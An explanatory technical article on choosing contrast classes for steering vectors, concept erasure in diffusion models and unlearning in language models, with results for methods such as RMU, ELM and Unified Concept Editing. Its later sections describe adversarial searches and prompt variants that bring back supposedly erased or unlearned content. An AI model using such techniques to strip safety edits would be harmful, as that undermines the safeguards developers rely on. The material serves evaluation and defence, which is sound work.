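Everything that isn't an animal still serves as a contrast class here, because it sets the zero point. The researchers subtracted the average of the whole vocabulary from every word vector and rescaled the results so that they varied equally in all directions. They then estimated the "animal" vector from the animal words alone.

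They tested this on Gemma-2B with WordNet, a database that sorts English words into a hierarchy of categories. They used 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories, fitting each vector to 70% of the category's words and holding out the rest. The theorem predicts a value of 1 for members of a category and 0 for other words. For the nouns, held-out members averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the word vectors, the average for held-out members fell to about 0, so the fit depends on meaning.

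Adding the vector for plant versus animal to the model's activations multiplied the odds of an animal word over a plant word by about 170 on average. The odds of a reptile word over a mammal word hardly changed on average, though individual pairs often shifted by a factor of two or three in either direction.

The theory also predicts that "animal" is perpendicular to "mammal" minus "animal", and the measurements matched. A blog post, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, disputes the importance of this result. The post reports similar right angles between joy and sadness, between categories of random objects such as toasters and penguins, and even in untrained word vectors. It attributes them to the rescaling step and the number of dimensions, since random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway. This is a good objection to the evidence from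 angles, but not to the test on held-out words, which shuffled vectors failed. More recently, *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) concluded that the hierarchical structure is real, but comes from which words appear near each other and doesn't require exactly perpendicular directions.

A concept with no opposite may still have a parent category, and subtracting the parent is better than subtracting nothing, even if the hierarchy is only approximate. For example, suppose "bird" is (1, 1, 0) and "mammal" is (1, 0, 1), where the first number is the animal part that they share. Removing the "bird" direction changes "mammal" to (0.5, −0.5, 1), which halves its animal part. If we first subtract "animal", (1, 0, 0), from "bird", the direction becomes (0, 1, 0), and removing it leaves "mammal" unchanged.

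The method works only at the model's final layer, and *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that it can't handle names that take more than one token, such as Babe Ruth. According to the blog post, it's also unclear how to define sycophancy or truthfulness this way. Developers need a cruder method for behaviors like these.

### When every paraphrase draws the same picture

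Image models sometimes reproduce a training picture almost exactly when the prompt is its original caption. Kumari and colleagues tried to stop this for eight pictures in Stable Diffusion. They wanted the model to draw something with similar content instead, so they asked ChatGPT for five anchor prompts per picture. These prompts often produced the memorized picture too.

They therefore asked for more paraphrases and checked what each one produced. They used the original caption and the three paraphrases that reproduced the picture most often as targets, and the ten that reproduced it least often as anchors. They then generated 1,000 images from these anchors, discarded those too similar to the memorized picture, and trained on the rest.

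The share of images generated from the original captions that were close copies fell from 60.1% before training to 0.3% afterwards. For one caption, about a trailer for the game *The Long Dark*, it fell from 100% to zero.

As with "cartoon mouse" and Mickey Mouse, an anchor prompt's suitability depends on what the model draws for it, not on how harmless it sounds. Screening the images alone might not have been enough, because the model imitates its own response to the prompt, which may still be biased toward the memorized picture.

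The 0.3% covers only the captions that the researchers set out to fix. They used the same copy detector to filter the training images and to score the results, so a kind of copy that it misses could have passed the filter and gone uncounted in the results. In later tests, *Unmasking the Veil* (2024) got a model treated this way to produce its target, "bitcoin", from a vague sentence about volatile cryptocurrency investments. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) searched for the starting noise instead of the prompt and found that models edited with leading erasure methods could still generate high-quality images of the supposedly erased concepts.

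### Asking a chatbot for a replacement

In *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning*, Fuchi and Takagi (2024) compared their method with Unified Concept Editing. To choose anchors for Unified Concept Editing, they asked ChatGPT what concept each target should be guided toward and told it to answer with one name.

| Target | ChatGPT's anchor | What the edited model drew |
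|---|---|---|
| Banana | Fruit | Various fruits |
| Eiffel Tower | Paris | Views of Paris |
| Monet's style | Impressionism | Much the same as before |
| Van Gogh's style | Post-Impressionism | Pictures resembling *The Starry Night* |
| Mickey Mouse | Disney | Sometimes a figure like Mickey |
| Grumpy Cat | Internet Meme | Images of much lower quality |

Fuchi and Takagi attribute the Grumpy Cat result to the anchor. This target had a perfectly good counterpart, "cat", but ChatGPT named something associated with Grumpy Cat instead of something that could take her place. The prompt in their test was "A Grumpy cat laying in the sun", and an Internet meme can't lie in the sun. "Disney" and "Post-Impressionism" have a different fault, because they include the target. (Amara and colleagues later tested the same anchors for Grumpy Cat and Van Gogh, with the disappointing results described earlier.)

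A better request would give the chatbot several ordinary prompts and ask what could replace the target in all of them.

Fuchi and Takagi's own method has no anchor. It takes four photos of the target and slightly changes the text encoder so that the model gets worse at reconstructing them. The model then drew a dog in place of Snoopy and an ordinary cat in place of Grumpy Cat. Across ten classes of object, a classifier recognized the target in 2.6% of images, down from 85%. But the developer has little control over the replacement. The Eiffel Tower became some other tower when the method used real photos, but a building when it used four generated images.

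### Subtracting the average of everything

For steering a language model, the simplest substitute for a missing counterpart is the average activation over a sample of ordinary training data. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues, 2023) proposed this for behaviors that are easier to illustrate than to define. This average is roughly the constant part b that all of the model's activations share, so subtracting it from the target's average leaves mainly the part due to the behavior.

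Without this subtraction, the constant part can hide the behavior completely. The researchers averaged GPT-2 XL's activations on fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, then looked up the words closest to each average. The three lists were identical and began with "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After mean-centring, the fantasy list began with "enchanted", the science fiction list began with "humankind", and the sports list included "victorious" and "cheering".

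Mean-centring also improved *function vectors*, which make a model carry out a task such as naming a country's capital. In GPT-J-6B, accuracy over six tasks was 45.7% with centring and 29.2% without it. Most of the gain came from two of the tasks, and centring didn't help at every layer.

Another experiment steered GPT-2 Small as it continued toxic comments. A centred vector built from loving texts reduced toxicity more than either the same vector without centring or a vector made by subtracting "hate" from "love", but it also made the continuations more affectionate. A centred vector built from ordinary non-toxic comments reduced toxicity without making the text much more positive. So a developer who can't say what the opposite of toxicity is can collect acceptable comments and steer toward those.

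Subtracting this average, like subtracting the general pool in the stab-wound example, leaves the vector with features that usually accompany the target. For example, a fantasy vector made by subtracting the average over general training data probably also encodes that the text is a story. Subtracting the average over stories of many genres would remove that, so the best reference is usually the narrowest collection that contains both the target and its alternatives.

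Venhoff and colleagues used a narrow reference of this kind for reasoning habits. They collected a model's chains of reasoning for 500 tasks and had GPT-4o label the sentences in which the model backtracked, expressed uncertainty or tested an example. For each habit, they averaged the activations over the labelled passages, including the token just before each one, and subtracted the average over the full dataset. Both averages came from the same model's reasoning on the same tasks, so the features they share should largely cancel. On 50 new tasks, adding the vector for uncertainty or for testing examples increased that habit and subtracting it reduced the habit, as with backtracking.

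A vector like this might only encourage words such as "wait" that often begin a backtrack. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) tested this by checking which words its backtracking vectors directly promote. Vectors computed from the base model, before any training in reasoning, didn't promote backtracking words but still caused backtracking in the reasoning model. Vectors from later layers did promote such words but steered less well. So the average over everything seems to have been a good enough contrast for backtracking.

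Venhoff and colleagues did not steer two behaviors, restating the task and making deductions. They considered steering these conceptually ill-defined because restating happens once, at the start, and every language model makes deductions. The factor 1 − f given earlier is consistent with this, since it falls to zero when every example contains the behavior.

### A random destination

*Unlearning* methods try to remove knowledge from a trained model without training it again from the beginning. One of these, *representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives the forbidden text no meaningful destination. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes how it works. The developer supplies texts to forget and texts to retain, and training reduces

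$$\|a'(\text{forget}) - c\,r\|^2 + \lambda\,\|a'(\text{retain}) - a(\text{retain})\|^2$$

where a and a′ are the activations before and after the edit, r is a random vector of length one, c sets how far to push, and λ sets the weight on preservation. The harmless texts do only one of the contrast class's three jobs here, which is to mark what the edit must preserve. They don't have to be counterparts of the forbidden texts, although harmless texts on nearby subjects should protect more of the surrounding knowledge.

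In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) tested RMU on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone build weapons. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology questions fell from 64.4% to 30.5%, where guessing would score 25%, and its general knowledge score fell by only one point. But the edited model wrote much less fluently about the forbidden subject. The *perplexity* of its text, which measures how unpredictable the text is to another language model, rose from 6.0 to 24.8. RMU did worse in Llama 3 8B, where accuracy on the biology questions was still 49.4% and the general knowledge score fell by 22 points.

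According to *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026), a lower WMDP score indicates stronger unlearning. That interpretation is doubtful when the destination is random, because a model whose activations no longer make sense may fail the questions even if it still has the knowledge.

Later work shows that the destination can be arbitrary but has to stay constant. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tried a related method on Zephyr-7B. With one fixed random vector, the WMDP score fell from 54.4 to 26.5, but with a new random vector at each step the model failed to unlearn, apparently because the updates canceled each other. Training therefore moves the model toward one particular vector, which may not be neutral. The paper's subtitle refers to "controllable side behaviors and capabilities".

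*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticizes RMU for disturbing all features in a meaningless direction. Its method uses an importance map to concentrate the disturbance on selected features. The direction is still random, with each coordinate independently set to +1 or −1, so any improvement in selectivity probably comes from the map.

### Generic names

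Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, asked what a model would write if it had never been trained on the Harry Potter books. They first considered training Llama-2-7B to be bad at predicting the text, but most of the words in a novel are unrelated to its plot. If the text reads "Hello. My name is Harry", penalizing the last word mainly damages the model's ability to complete "my name is". Also, a model trained not to answer "Ron" when asked for Harry's best friend will answer "Hermione".

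Eldan and Russinovich had GPT-4 extract expressions peculiar to the Harry Potter books and suggest a generic replacement for each. The list has about 1,500 entries and replaces Hogwarts with "Mystic Academy", Quidditch with "Skyball" and Harry with "Jon". The researchers ran the unedited model on passages with these replacements to get its prediction for each next word, then trained the model to make the same predictions on the original passages. They kept the original names in the input because they wanted to break the link between Harry and magic, and renaming Harry everywhere would have preserved it.

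This caused a problem with repeated names. The model could learn to continue "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is" with "Jon" instead of "Harry". To reduce this, they left later appearances of a name out of the training objective and lowered the probability of stand-ins that had already appeared.

They combined the stand-ins with a second contrast that needs no harmless examples. They trained a copy of the model further on the books and treated the words that it now favored more strongly as signs of Harry Potter knowledge. With v for a model's scores for the possible next words, the generic prediction is

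$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{base}} - \alpha\,\max(0,\ v_{\text{extra}} - v_{\text{base}})$$

Here the target is compared with a smaller dose of itself.

The edited model's scores on seven standard tests fell by at most 2.3 points. It continued "Ron and Hermione went" with "to the park to play some basketball", and it described Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director. A model that no longer gives the true answer may give a false one, which does little harm when the subject is fictional but could be defamatory when the subject is a real person.

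This result is now mainly of historical interest. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) describes harder tests for the same model, such as prompts that work around its training and prompts that mention a few characters. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues concluded that the method hadn't fully removed the knowledge. Eldan and Russinovich themselves expected trouble with textbooks and other non-fiction. Renaming Hogwarts does no harm, but a chemistry text that gave every compound an invented name would teach the model vague or false statements about real substances.

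### The model's own answer as a novice

For factual knowledge, Gandikota and colleagues proposed a contrast that the model supplies itself. Their method is called Erasure of Language Memory (ELM). It runs the model on the same forbidden text with two different introductions, one saying that the writer is an expert in the subject and the other that the writer is a novice. The edited model learns to predict each next word w with probability

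$$P_{\text{new}}(w) \propto P(w)\left(\frac{P(w \mid \text{novice})}{P(w \mid \text{expert})}\right)^{\eta}$$

where P comes from the original model and η sets the strength. In logarithms, this is almost the formula for ESD, with the novice in place of the empty prompt inside the bracket.

Suppose the text is "Harry Potter's school is called" and only two continuations are possible, "Hogwarts" and "something". Without an introduction, the model gives each a probability of 50%. It gives "Hogwarts" 80% as an expert and 10% as a novice. With η = 1, the weight for "Hogwarts" is 0.5 × 0.1/0.8 ≈ 0.06 and the weight for "something" is 0.5 × 0.9/0.2 = 2.25. After the edit, "Hogwarts" has a probability of about 3%. A word that experts and novices are equally likely to use keeps its weight, so ordinary grammar should survive.

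This contrast is closely matched because the subject and the text are the same on both sides. As with other opposite instructions, the confound is everything else the model associates with the role. If it associates novices with short, hesitant sentences, the edit will make those more likely too.

The table compares ELM with RMU in two models. The first two columns are percentages of questions answered correctly.

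| Model and method | Weapons biology | General knowledge | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, unedited | 64.4 | 58.5 | 6.0 |
| Random direction (RMU) | 30.5 | 57.5 | 24.8 |
| Novice and expert (ELM) | 29.7 | 56.6 | 10.9 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, unedited | 71.3 | 63.7 | 3.6 |
| Random direction (RMU) | 46.2 | 56.5 | 3.0 |
| Novice and expert (ELM) | 32.2 | 61.6 | 7.4 |

In Llama, ELM removed much more of the target than RMU did and damaged general knowledge less. Gandikota and colleagues also say ELM produces more fluent text, but the table supports this only for Zephyr. In Llama, RMU has the lower perplexity, though repetitive text can also have low perplexity.

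ELM needed an extra training term to keep small models fluent on the forbidden subject, but did not need it for Llama 3 70B or Qwen 2.5 32B. The researchers think larger models are better at telling expert writing from novice writing. If so, this contrast would become more useful as models improve, although the two large models date from 2024.

### Refusing, or returning nothing

The developer can also have the system decline instead of choosing a replacement. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) tested simple versions of this, including a filter that substitutes a fixed message. The model's knowledge stays intact, so whenever the filter misses a request, the user gets the complete answer. In one of the paper's tests, every output was either the fixed message or the correct answer word for word.

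Telling a model to pretend not to know the subject is less attractive. One Llama 2 reply that the paper counts as successful unlearning was "I'm afraid I've never heard of such a thing, Hermione." Saying plainly that the service doesn't discuss the subject is more honest, and the user can then look elsewhere.

Refusals work better as an output than as a contrast class. If a developer subtracts the activations for refusals from those for forbidden replies, the resulting vector also points away from refusing, for the reasons given in the section on steering. Using an empty prompt as the contrast has a similar drawback in image erasure, because it removes whatever the target shares with neighboring concepts.

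### When people disagree about the acceptable version

In the example of slanted political answers, suppose three numbers represent slant, setting out several views, and declining to answer. Slanted answers are (3, 0, 0), balanced ones are (0, 3, 0), and refusals are (0, 0, 3). If the contrast class contains balanced answers and refusals in equal numbers, the difference is (3, −1.5, −1.5).

This works well as a detector. Slanted answers score 2.45, and both acceptable kinds score −1.22. The two sides only have to agree that neither acceptable kind is forbidden, even if they disagree about which is best.

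Mixing balanced answers and refusals in the contrast class is a bad compromise for steering. Subtracting the resulting vector from a slanted answer gives (0, 1.5, 1.5), which is half a balanced answer and half a refusal, and the model may produce something incoherent. Someone has to choose one of the two as the target, or offer users a setting and compute a separate vector for each choice.

People may disagree about whether an example is forbidden, as they did with pictures of people in bikinis. A developer can leave such examples out of both the forbidden and the harmless set, as with disputed labels for a filter, and then check how the finished edit treats them.

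### Choosing a substitute, or giving up on a direction

Before using any of these substitutes, it helps to try replacing the target in a dozen realistic examples. "Being about an animal" has no opposite in general, but in a particular sentence a van may work in place of a dog. If people can write such replacements and agree that they're acceptable, the examples and their replacements are matched pairs, and the ordinary methods apply.

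If people can't write a counterpart for a behavior, the behavior may be too broad. "Manipulation" has no obvious counterpart, but flattery can be paired with an honest assessment, a false deadline with a real one, and a threat with a plain warning. Splitting a behavior makes sense when people can write a counterpart for each part and consistently tell the parts apart. Another sign that a behavior should be split is that the differences between individual pairs fall into separate groups. Each extra vector can do damage, though, so parts with nearly identical vectors should be recombined.

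For targets that don't divide like this, the choice depends on what the developer wants to achieve.

| Aim | Substitute | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Detect or steer a style or habit | The average over the narrowest collection that includes it | Features that usually accompany the habit |
| Remove a fictional world from a language model | Generic names | Invented answers and leftover knowledge |
| Remove specialist knowledge | The model's answer as a novice | A novice's style as well as a novice's ignorance |
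| Stop an image model from copying one picture | Anchors chosen by checking their output | Copies from prompts that nobody tried |
| Keep a service off a subject | A filter with an honest refusal | Complete answers whenever the filter misses |

The table omits a random destination because the novice contrast removed at least as much in the direct comparisons and gave the model something sensible to write. A random destination may still be reasonable when the model never needs to write coherently about the subject.

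Some targets don't suit a direction. If the target is a particular picture or passage, comparing each output with the original is simpler and easier to check. If the rule depends on facts outside the text or image, such as whether a person is real or has given consent, the system must look them up or ask. If the individual differences still point in different directions after splitting, or the vector steers no better than a random one of the same length, a different contrast class is unlikely to help. The developer should then train a more flexible classifier on labelled examples, or restrict what the system is allowed to do.

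## Testing what was actually removed

People who build a filter, vector or erased model usually test it on examples that resemble the ones they built it from and probably share the same confounds. Anyone deciding whether to accept it needs different examples, and should set a limit for each test before seeing any results.

Each test also needs a baseline from the unedited model. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025), forks are among the easiest objects to erase. A classifier recognized the fork in only 9.5% of images after Unified Concept Editing, but it had recognized the fork in only 37.3% before the edit.

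Small samples can also mislead. If the target appears in none of 200 images, its true rate could still be 1.5%, because a model with that rate produces 200 clean images about one time in twenty.

### Rebuild it with other harmless examples

Before changing anything, it helps to check that a stored steering vector is the one its documented pairs produce. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* describes how to do this for its own vectors, each built from about 50 pairs of prompts. The method is to run the pairs through the model again, average the differences and compute the cosine between the result and the stored vector. A low cosine could mean that someone changed the template or read the wrong layer. A high cosine doesn't show that the contrast class was well chosen, since pairs with a confound will reproduce the same confounded vector.

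The next test keeps the target examples and changes the contrast class. If the original contrast class was a general pool, the new one can be look-alikes. If there are no matched examples, it can be the average over the full dataset, which Venhoff and colleagues used.

The two vectors should have the same length when their effects are compared. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that vectors built from examples with a larger gap between right and wrong answers steered more strongly, but that giving the vectors equal lengths removed much of the difference. Hiramatsu and colleagues set the length to a fixed multiple of the average length of the contrast class's activations. With two contrast classes, the average from one of them should set the length of both vectors.

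Rebuilding the vector from more examples of the same kind is a weaker test. *VERS* (2026) did this for a direction that shortens a reasoning model's answers, and changing the averaging rule gave a cosine of 0.999 with the original. The direction was stable, but both versions would share any confound, as with the 30 vectors for stripes.

Very different vectors can steer alike, so a low cosine between the two is not a reason to reject either. The examples on which they differ are more informative. In the stab-wound example, the directions from the general pool and the look-alikes have a cosine of 0.64 and give the same results on typical requests. They differ on the stab-wound question and the letter to defraud pensioners, the two requests that the general-pool direction gets wrong.

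With a real filter, the tester can put the two scores on the same scale, rank a sample of traffic by the gap between them, and have people read the hundred examples with the largest gaps. For an image model that has had a concept erased, the tester can do the equivalent by repeating the erasure with a second anchor and comparing images made from the same prompts and starting noise.

### Ask for the target in other ways

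An edit that works for the target's usual name can fail for other ways people refer to it. Saha and colleagues tested this with 79 everyday objects in 11 categories. They combined each object with sizes, colors and materials to get 5,056 prompts, such as one for a small red wooden car. They applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion, generated four images per prompt, and checked the images with a classifier and with models that answer questions about pictures.

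Erasing a category hardly affected its members. After the edits for "vehicle", prompts for particular vehicles still produced a recognizable vehicle in 92% to 95% of images, compared with 96% before. In seven of the 11 categories, the rate stayed above 80% for all six methods. Adding an adjective could also bring the target back. In one example, the edited models no longer drew a bird for "a bird" but did for "a red bird".

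The main fault here is that the target examples covered one name but not the things that fall under it. An anchor such as "car" would make the problem worse, as "cartoon mouse" would for Mickey Mouse.

Erasing the variants as well can help. For objects such as couches and teddy bears, Saha and colleagues found that erasing 63 variants one at a time removed the object more effectively than erasing them all at once. They measured only how well the target disappeared, so a developer who makes 63 successive edits should check neighboring concepts again.

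An erased target can reappear when a prompt mentions things usually found with it, even if the prompt doesn't name it. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model with blood erased may still produce what looks like a bloodstain when the prompt includes words such as "wound" and "stain". They also found that targets came back most often when BERT predicted them much more strongly in related scenes than in neutral ones. A tester could therefore start with scenes where a reader would expect the target. If it reappears there, the anchor may share too many of the target's associations.

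### One score for several results

Zhang and colleagues combine three results into a harmonic mean. Let T be the share of images in which a classifier still recognizes the target, S the same share for its synonyms, and U the share in which it recognizes unrelated concepts that should have survived. The score is

$$H = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{1-T} + \dfrac{1}{1-S} + \dfrac{1}{U}}$$

When they erased "dog" with an empty prompt as the anchor, the classifier still recognized a dog in 97.5% of images, so 1 − T is only 0.025. The calculation is

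$$\frac{3}{1/0.025 + 1/0.51 + 1/0.92} = \frac{3}{40 + 1.96 + 1.09} = 0.070$$

or 7.0 on a scale of 100. The failure to remove the target contributes 40 of the 43 in the denominator, and good results elsewhere can't make up for it. An ordinary average would give this edit 48.5.

| Anchor for "dog" | Target still recognized | Synonyms still recognized | Unrelated concepts preserved | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
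|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 97.5% | 49.0% | 92.0% | 48.5 | 7.0 |
| General ("ground") | 74.5% | 51.7% | 89.4% | 54.4 | 42.2 |
| Sibling ("cat") | 3.0% | 3.7% | 94.0% | 95.8 | 95.7 |

The synonym column also has to be read against a baseline, because the classifier recognized a dog in only 64% of the unedited model's images for "canine" and the other synonyms. With the empty prompt, the edited model kept about three quarters of that recognition rate, not half.

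### Score the neighbors separately

The score leaves out the target's neighbors, which are the concepts most at risk. This made little difference for dogs, because the classifier still recognized wolves, lions and other neighbors in at least 96% of images with every anchor. It mattered more for pigs. With "sheep" as the anchor, neither the pig nor its synonyms were recognizable in any image, and unrelated concepts scored 95.6%, giving a harmonic mean of 98.5. But cows, goats, donkeys, llamas and alpacas scored only 85.6%, even though they were on the list of concepts to protect. With the empty prompt as the anchor, these animals scored slightly higher, at 87.6%.

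Zhang and colleagues also calculate the score with neighbors in place of unrelated concepts, which gives 94.7 for the pig. The original score leaves out neighbors, so it would still be 98.5 if they had fallen to 50%, while the version with neighbors would be 3/(1 + 1 + 2), or 75. A stricter score in the same paper subtracts the losses on both neighbors and unrelated concepts from 100 once the target is sufficiently suppressed. For the pig, this is 100 − 14.4 − 4.4, or 81.2.

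If neighbors are added to a large pool of unrelated concepts, damage to them is still easy to overlook in the average score. In the experiment with ten targets and five kinds of anchor, damage to neighbors was six to ten times the damage to random concepts. With sibling anchors, the scores fell by 2.3% for neighbors and 0.28% for random concepts. A test set with five neighbors and 95 random concepts would show an average fall of 0.38%.

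The loss can be much larger. When Saha and colleagues erased "cup", recognition of wine glasses fell from 91% to between 41% and 47%. Even the average over everything in their benchmark that should have survived fell from 92% to between 53% and 67%. This is hard to reconcile with Bui and colleagues' finding that most unrelated concepts were unaffected. The prompts may explain some of the difference, since most prompts in the benchmark specify two or three attributes as well as an object.

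If neighboring concepts degrade and unrelated ones don't, the anchor is probably too far from the target, or the list of protected concepts omits the ones that matter. A tester should set separate limits for the target, its synonyms, its neighbors and unrelated content, and use a combined score only to rank the candidates that meet all four.

### Try the harmless look-alikes

The look-alikes can be the safe questions in XSTest or harmful prompts rewritten to be harmless. They should come from a source the developer didn't use in training.

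Scoring in pairs makes the result harder to misread. Each pair matches a forbidden request with a harmless look-alike, and counts as correct only if the filter flags the forbidden request and passes the harmless one. A filter that flags everything or nothing scores zero. Schwarz's probe for Llama 3.1 8B flagged 69 of 70 harmless partners, so it could have got at most one pair right.

Steering vectors must be tested on prompts that could elicit the behavior. A request for a recipe won't show whether a vector has changed how often the model refuses. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* therefore includes borderline requests, such as one from a user who describes an authorized security test and asks how a common attack on logins works. If the model now refuses such requests, or answers harmful versions of them, the contrast class probably lacked examples near the boundary.

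### Compare with a random direction

Pushing a model's activations hard enough in any direction will change its output, so a steering vector should do clearly better than a random vector of equal magnitude. In *VERS*, the unsteered model averaged 2,158 tokens and 13.5 paragraphs expressing doubt per answer. Steering in a random direction barely changed the length, at 2,151 tokens, but reduced the doubt paragraphs to 10.6. The test was small, so the drop could be chance. Still, without a random control, a developer who measured only doubt might credit a useless vector with a 21% reduction.

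A vector of random numbers is a fairly easy control, because it largely misses the few dimensions in which activations vary most. For a harder control, you can mix the target and harmless examples, split them at random into two sets, subtract one set's average from the other's, and scale the result to the length of the real vector. This control reflects the variation in the real data but has no consistent connection to the target. If you repeat the split 20 times and the real vector beats all 20 controls, the probability of that happening by luck is 1 in 21.

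A random-direction control is not very informative when an edit removes a direction instead of adding one. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction accounts for about 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length on average, so removing it does almost nothing.

A vector that fails this test may come from two sets that are too similar, or from too few pairs. But measuring the distance between the sets can't replace the test. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) measured that distance for 50 behaviors and found no meaningful relationship between it and how well steering worked. Braun found weaker steering when the sets overlapped, but Braun's measure divided the distance by the spread within the sets, which may explain the difference.

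### Forecast the side effects of steering

A vector can pass all these tests and still change behaviors that nobody checked. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* measured this for 67 behaviors in two Gemma 3 models and Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers built a vector for each behavior and kept the 47 to 52 per model that reliably changed their target behavior. They steered at five strengths on 96 prompts covering coding, emotional support, fiction and other uses. Another language model scored the replies for all 67 behaviors, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. A vector's side effect on a behavior was the slope of that behavior's score against steering strength.

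Between 33% and 50% of the combinations, or about 22 to 33 per vector, showed a statistically significant side effect. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the vector's usable range of strengths. Random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007 points, although that control was small.

The side effects of steering weren't symmetric. In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine between two vectors is the same whichever one is used for steering, so it can't predict both effects. Even its best version explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. A low cosine with the refusal vector was no evidence that steering with a vector would leave refusal unchanged.

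The researchers then tried to forecast the effects without steering. Using ordinary replies, they trained a probe r for each behavior at a later layer, and a matrix W that predicts the later layer's activations from those at the layer where they add the vector v. The forecast is

$$(Wv)\cdot r$$

so a positive value means that the vector should strengthen the behavior.

For the 10% of side effects that this method predicted would be largest, it got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time. Always guessing the more common direction was right 50% to 58% of the time. Plain cosine was right for 66% to 75% of its own top 10%, and the difference between it and this method was within the margin of error for all three models. The method was better than cosine at ranking the effects of a given vector, or the effects on a given behavior, with average rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.39 compared with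 0.14 to 0.28. It was worse at finding the largest effects than a simple list of the behaviors that usually change most.

This is accurate enough to help a tester decide what to check first, but not to justify leaving a safety-critical behavior untested. It needs 1,300 to 2,000 unsteered replies, whereas measuring everything took about 128,000 steered ones per model.

About 64% of the variation followed one pattern: the model either elaborated more or became terser. Reply length alone explained at most 19% of the side effects, so the pattern wasn't just a matter of word count. If a vector meant to stop one behavior also makes replies brief or expansive, its contrast pairs may differ in detail as well as in the target behavior. Matching the level of detail on both sides of each pair is a sensible fix, although this study didn't test it.

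### Look at what appears instead

A classifier can stop detecting the target whether the model replaced it well or ruined the picture. Saha and colleagues tested for one kind of damage using prompts that named two objects, such as a blue couch and a potted plant. After they erased "couch", some models drew blue potted plants. Across all their tests, the attribute appeared on the wrong object in 35% of images from the unedited model and in 52% to 61% of images after erasure.

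They report that size leaks most often after the edit, but it also leaked most often before, in 55% of images. With most methods, color leakage increased more than size leakage, from 20% to between 46% and 50%.

One possible reason is that the edit removes the couch and leaves the word "blue" in the prompt with nothing else to describe. If so, a replacement that can be blue, such as an armchair, should cause less leakage than an empty prompt. Saha and colleagues didn't vary the anchor, so this needs testing.

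For language models, a tester can ask a second model what changed between the unsteered and steered replies, as Hiramatsu and colleagues do. It's best not to name the target in the question, because that may bias the answer. If the target was flattery and the answer is "refuses more often", the contrast class included a behavior the developer didn't intend to compare.

### Suppressed or removed

A model that no longer draws the target when asked may still be able to draw it. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish *avoidance*, where the edit redirects the prompt, from *removal*, where the model becomes unlikely to produce the target at all. They tested seven methods on ten objects and three artists' styles. In one test, a program searched for an input that would make the model draw the target again. The table gives the results for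 five of the methods.

| Method | Target recognized, ordinary prompt | Target recognized after search | Other concepts recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified Concept Editing | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD, prompt-reading layers only | 3.6% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 52.2% |

All five methods look successful on ordinary prompts. The search separates the first two, which mainly redirect the prompt, from the others. Gradient ascent trains the model to get worse at producing the target. The task-vector method trains a copy to get better at it, then moves the original model's weights in the opposite direction. STEREO searches for prompts that restore the target and trains against them. These three methods damaged other concepts more than the first two did.

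One stress test isn't enough. STEREO resisted the search, but when the unedited model made the first ten of 50 denoising steps and the edited model finished the picture, a classifier recognized the target in 21.2% of images, compared with 3.2% for gradient ascent. In another test, the models filled in a blank square at the center of a picture of the target, and the classifier recognized the target in 62% to 69% of the results. Those figures are harder to interpret because the classifier was given the whole picture, including the parts that the edited model hadn't drawn.

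Lu and colleagues also found that removal tends to produce a consistent replacement, while avoidance produces more varied pictures. But a consistent replacement isn't reliable evidence of removal when the developer has chosen an anchor, because the edit trains the model to produce that anchor every time.

Even with a better contrast class, the model would probably only learn to avoid the forbidden behavior and would still be capable of it. Avoidance may be enough for a company that runs the model on its own servers and can check every image. It's a poor basis for releasing the weights, since anyone could then run a search like this one.

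### From symptom to repair

The table lists the most likely fault for each symptom. Some of the repairs are inferred from the arithmetic or from related experiments, so anyone who makes one should repeat both the failed test and the test for neighbors.

| Symptom | Likely fault in the contrast class | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Two contrast classes give different verdicts on the same examples | At least one differs from the target in topic, wording or format | Read the disagreements and balance the feature behind them |
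| The target survives under its usual name | The counterpart is too close to the target or contains it | Inspect what the model produces for the counterpart, then choose a more distant one |
| Synonyms or subtypes bring the target back | The target examples cover too few names, or the counterpart is one of them | Add the missing names to the target set and replace the counterpart |
| The target returns in its usual surroundings | The counterpart shares the target's associations | Choose a sibling that people rarely find in those scenes |
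| Neighbors suffer but unrelated content doesn't | The counterpart is too distant, as an empty prompt often is | Use a closer sibling and protect a few important neighbors |
| A filter flags harmless look-alikes | The harmless set contains only ordinary examples | Add look-alikes, and forbidden examples without the shared feature |
| A vector does no better than a random one | The two sets are too similar, too small or badly labeled | Check the labels, add pairs, then try a looser contrast |
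| Steering also changes tone or level of detail | The pairs differ in these features too | Rewrite the pairs so that both sides match |
| Attributes move to other objects | The counterpart can't take the target's place in the prompt | Use a replacement that the same adjectives can describe |
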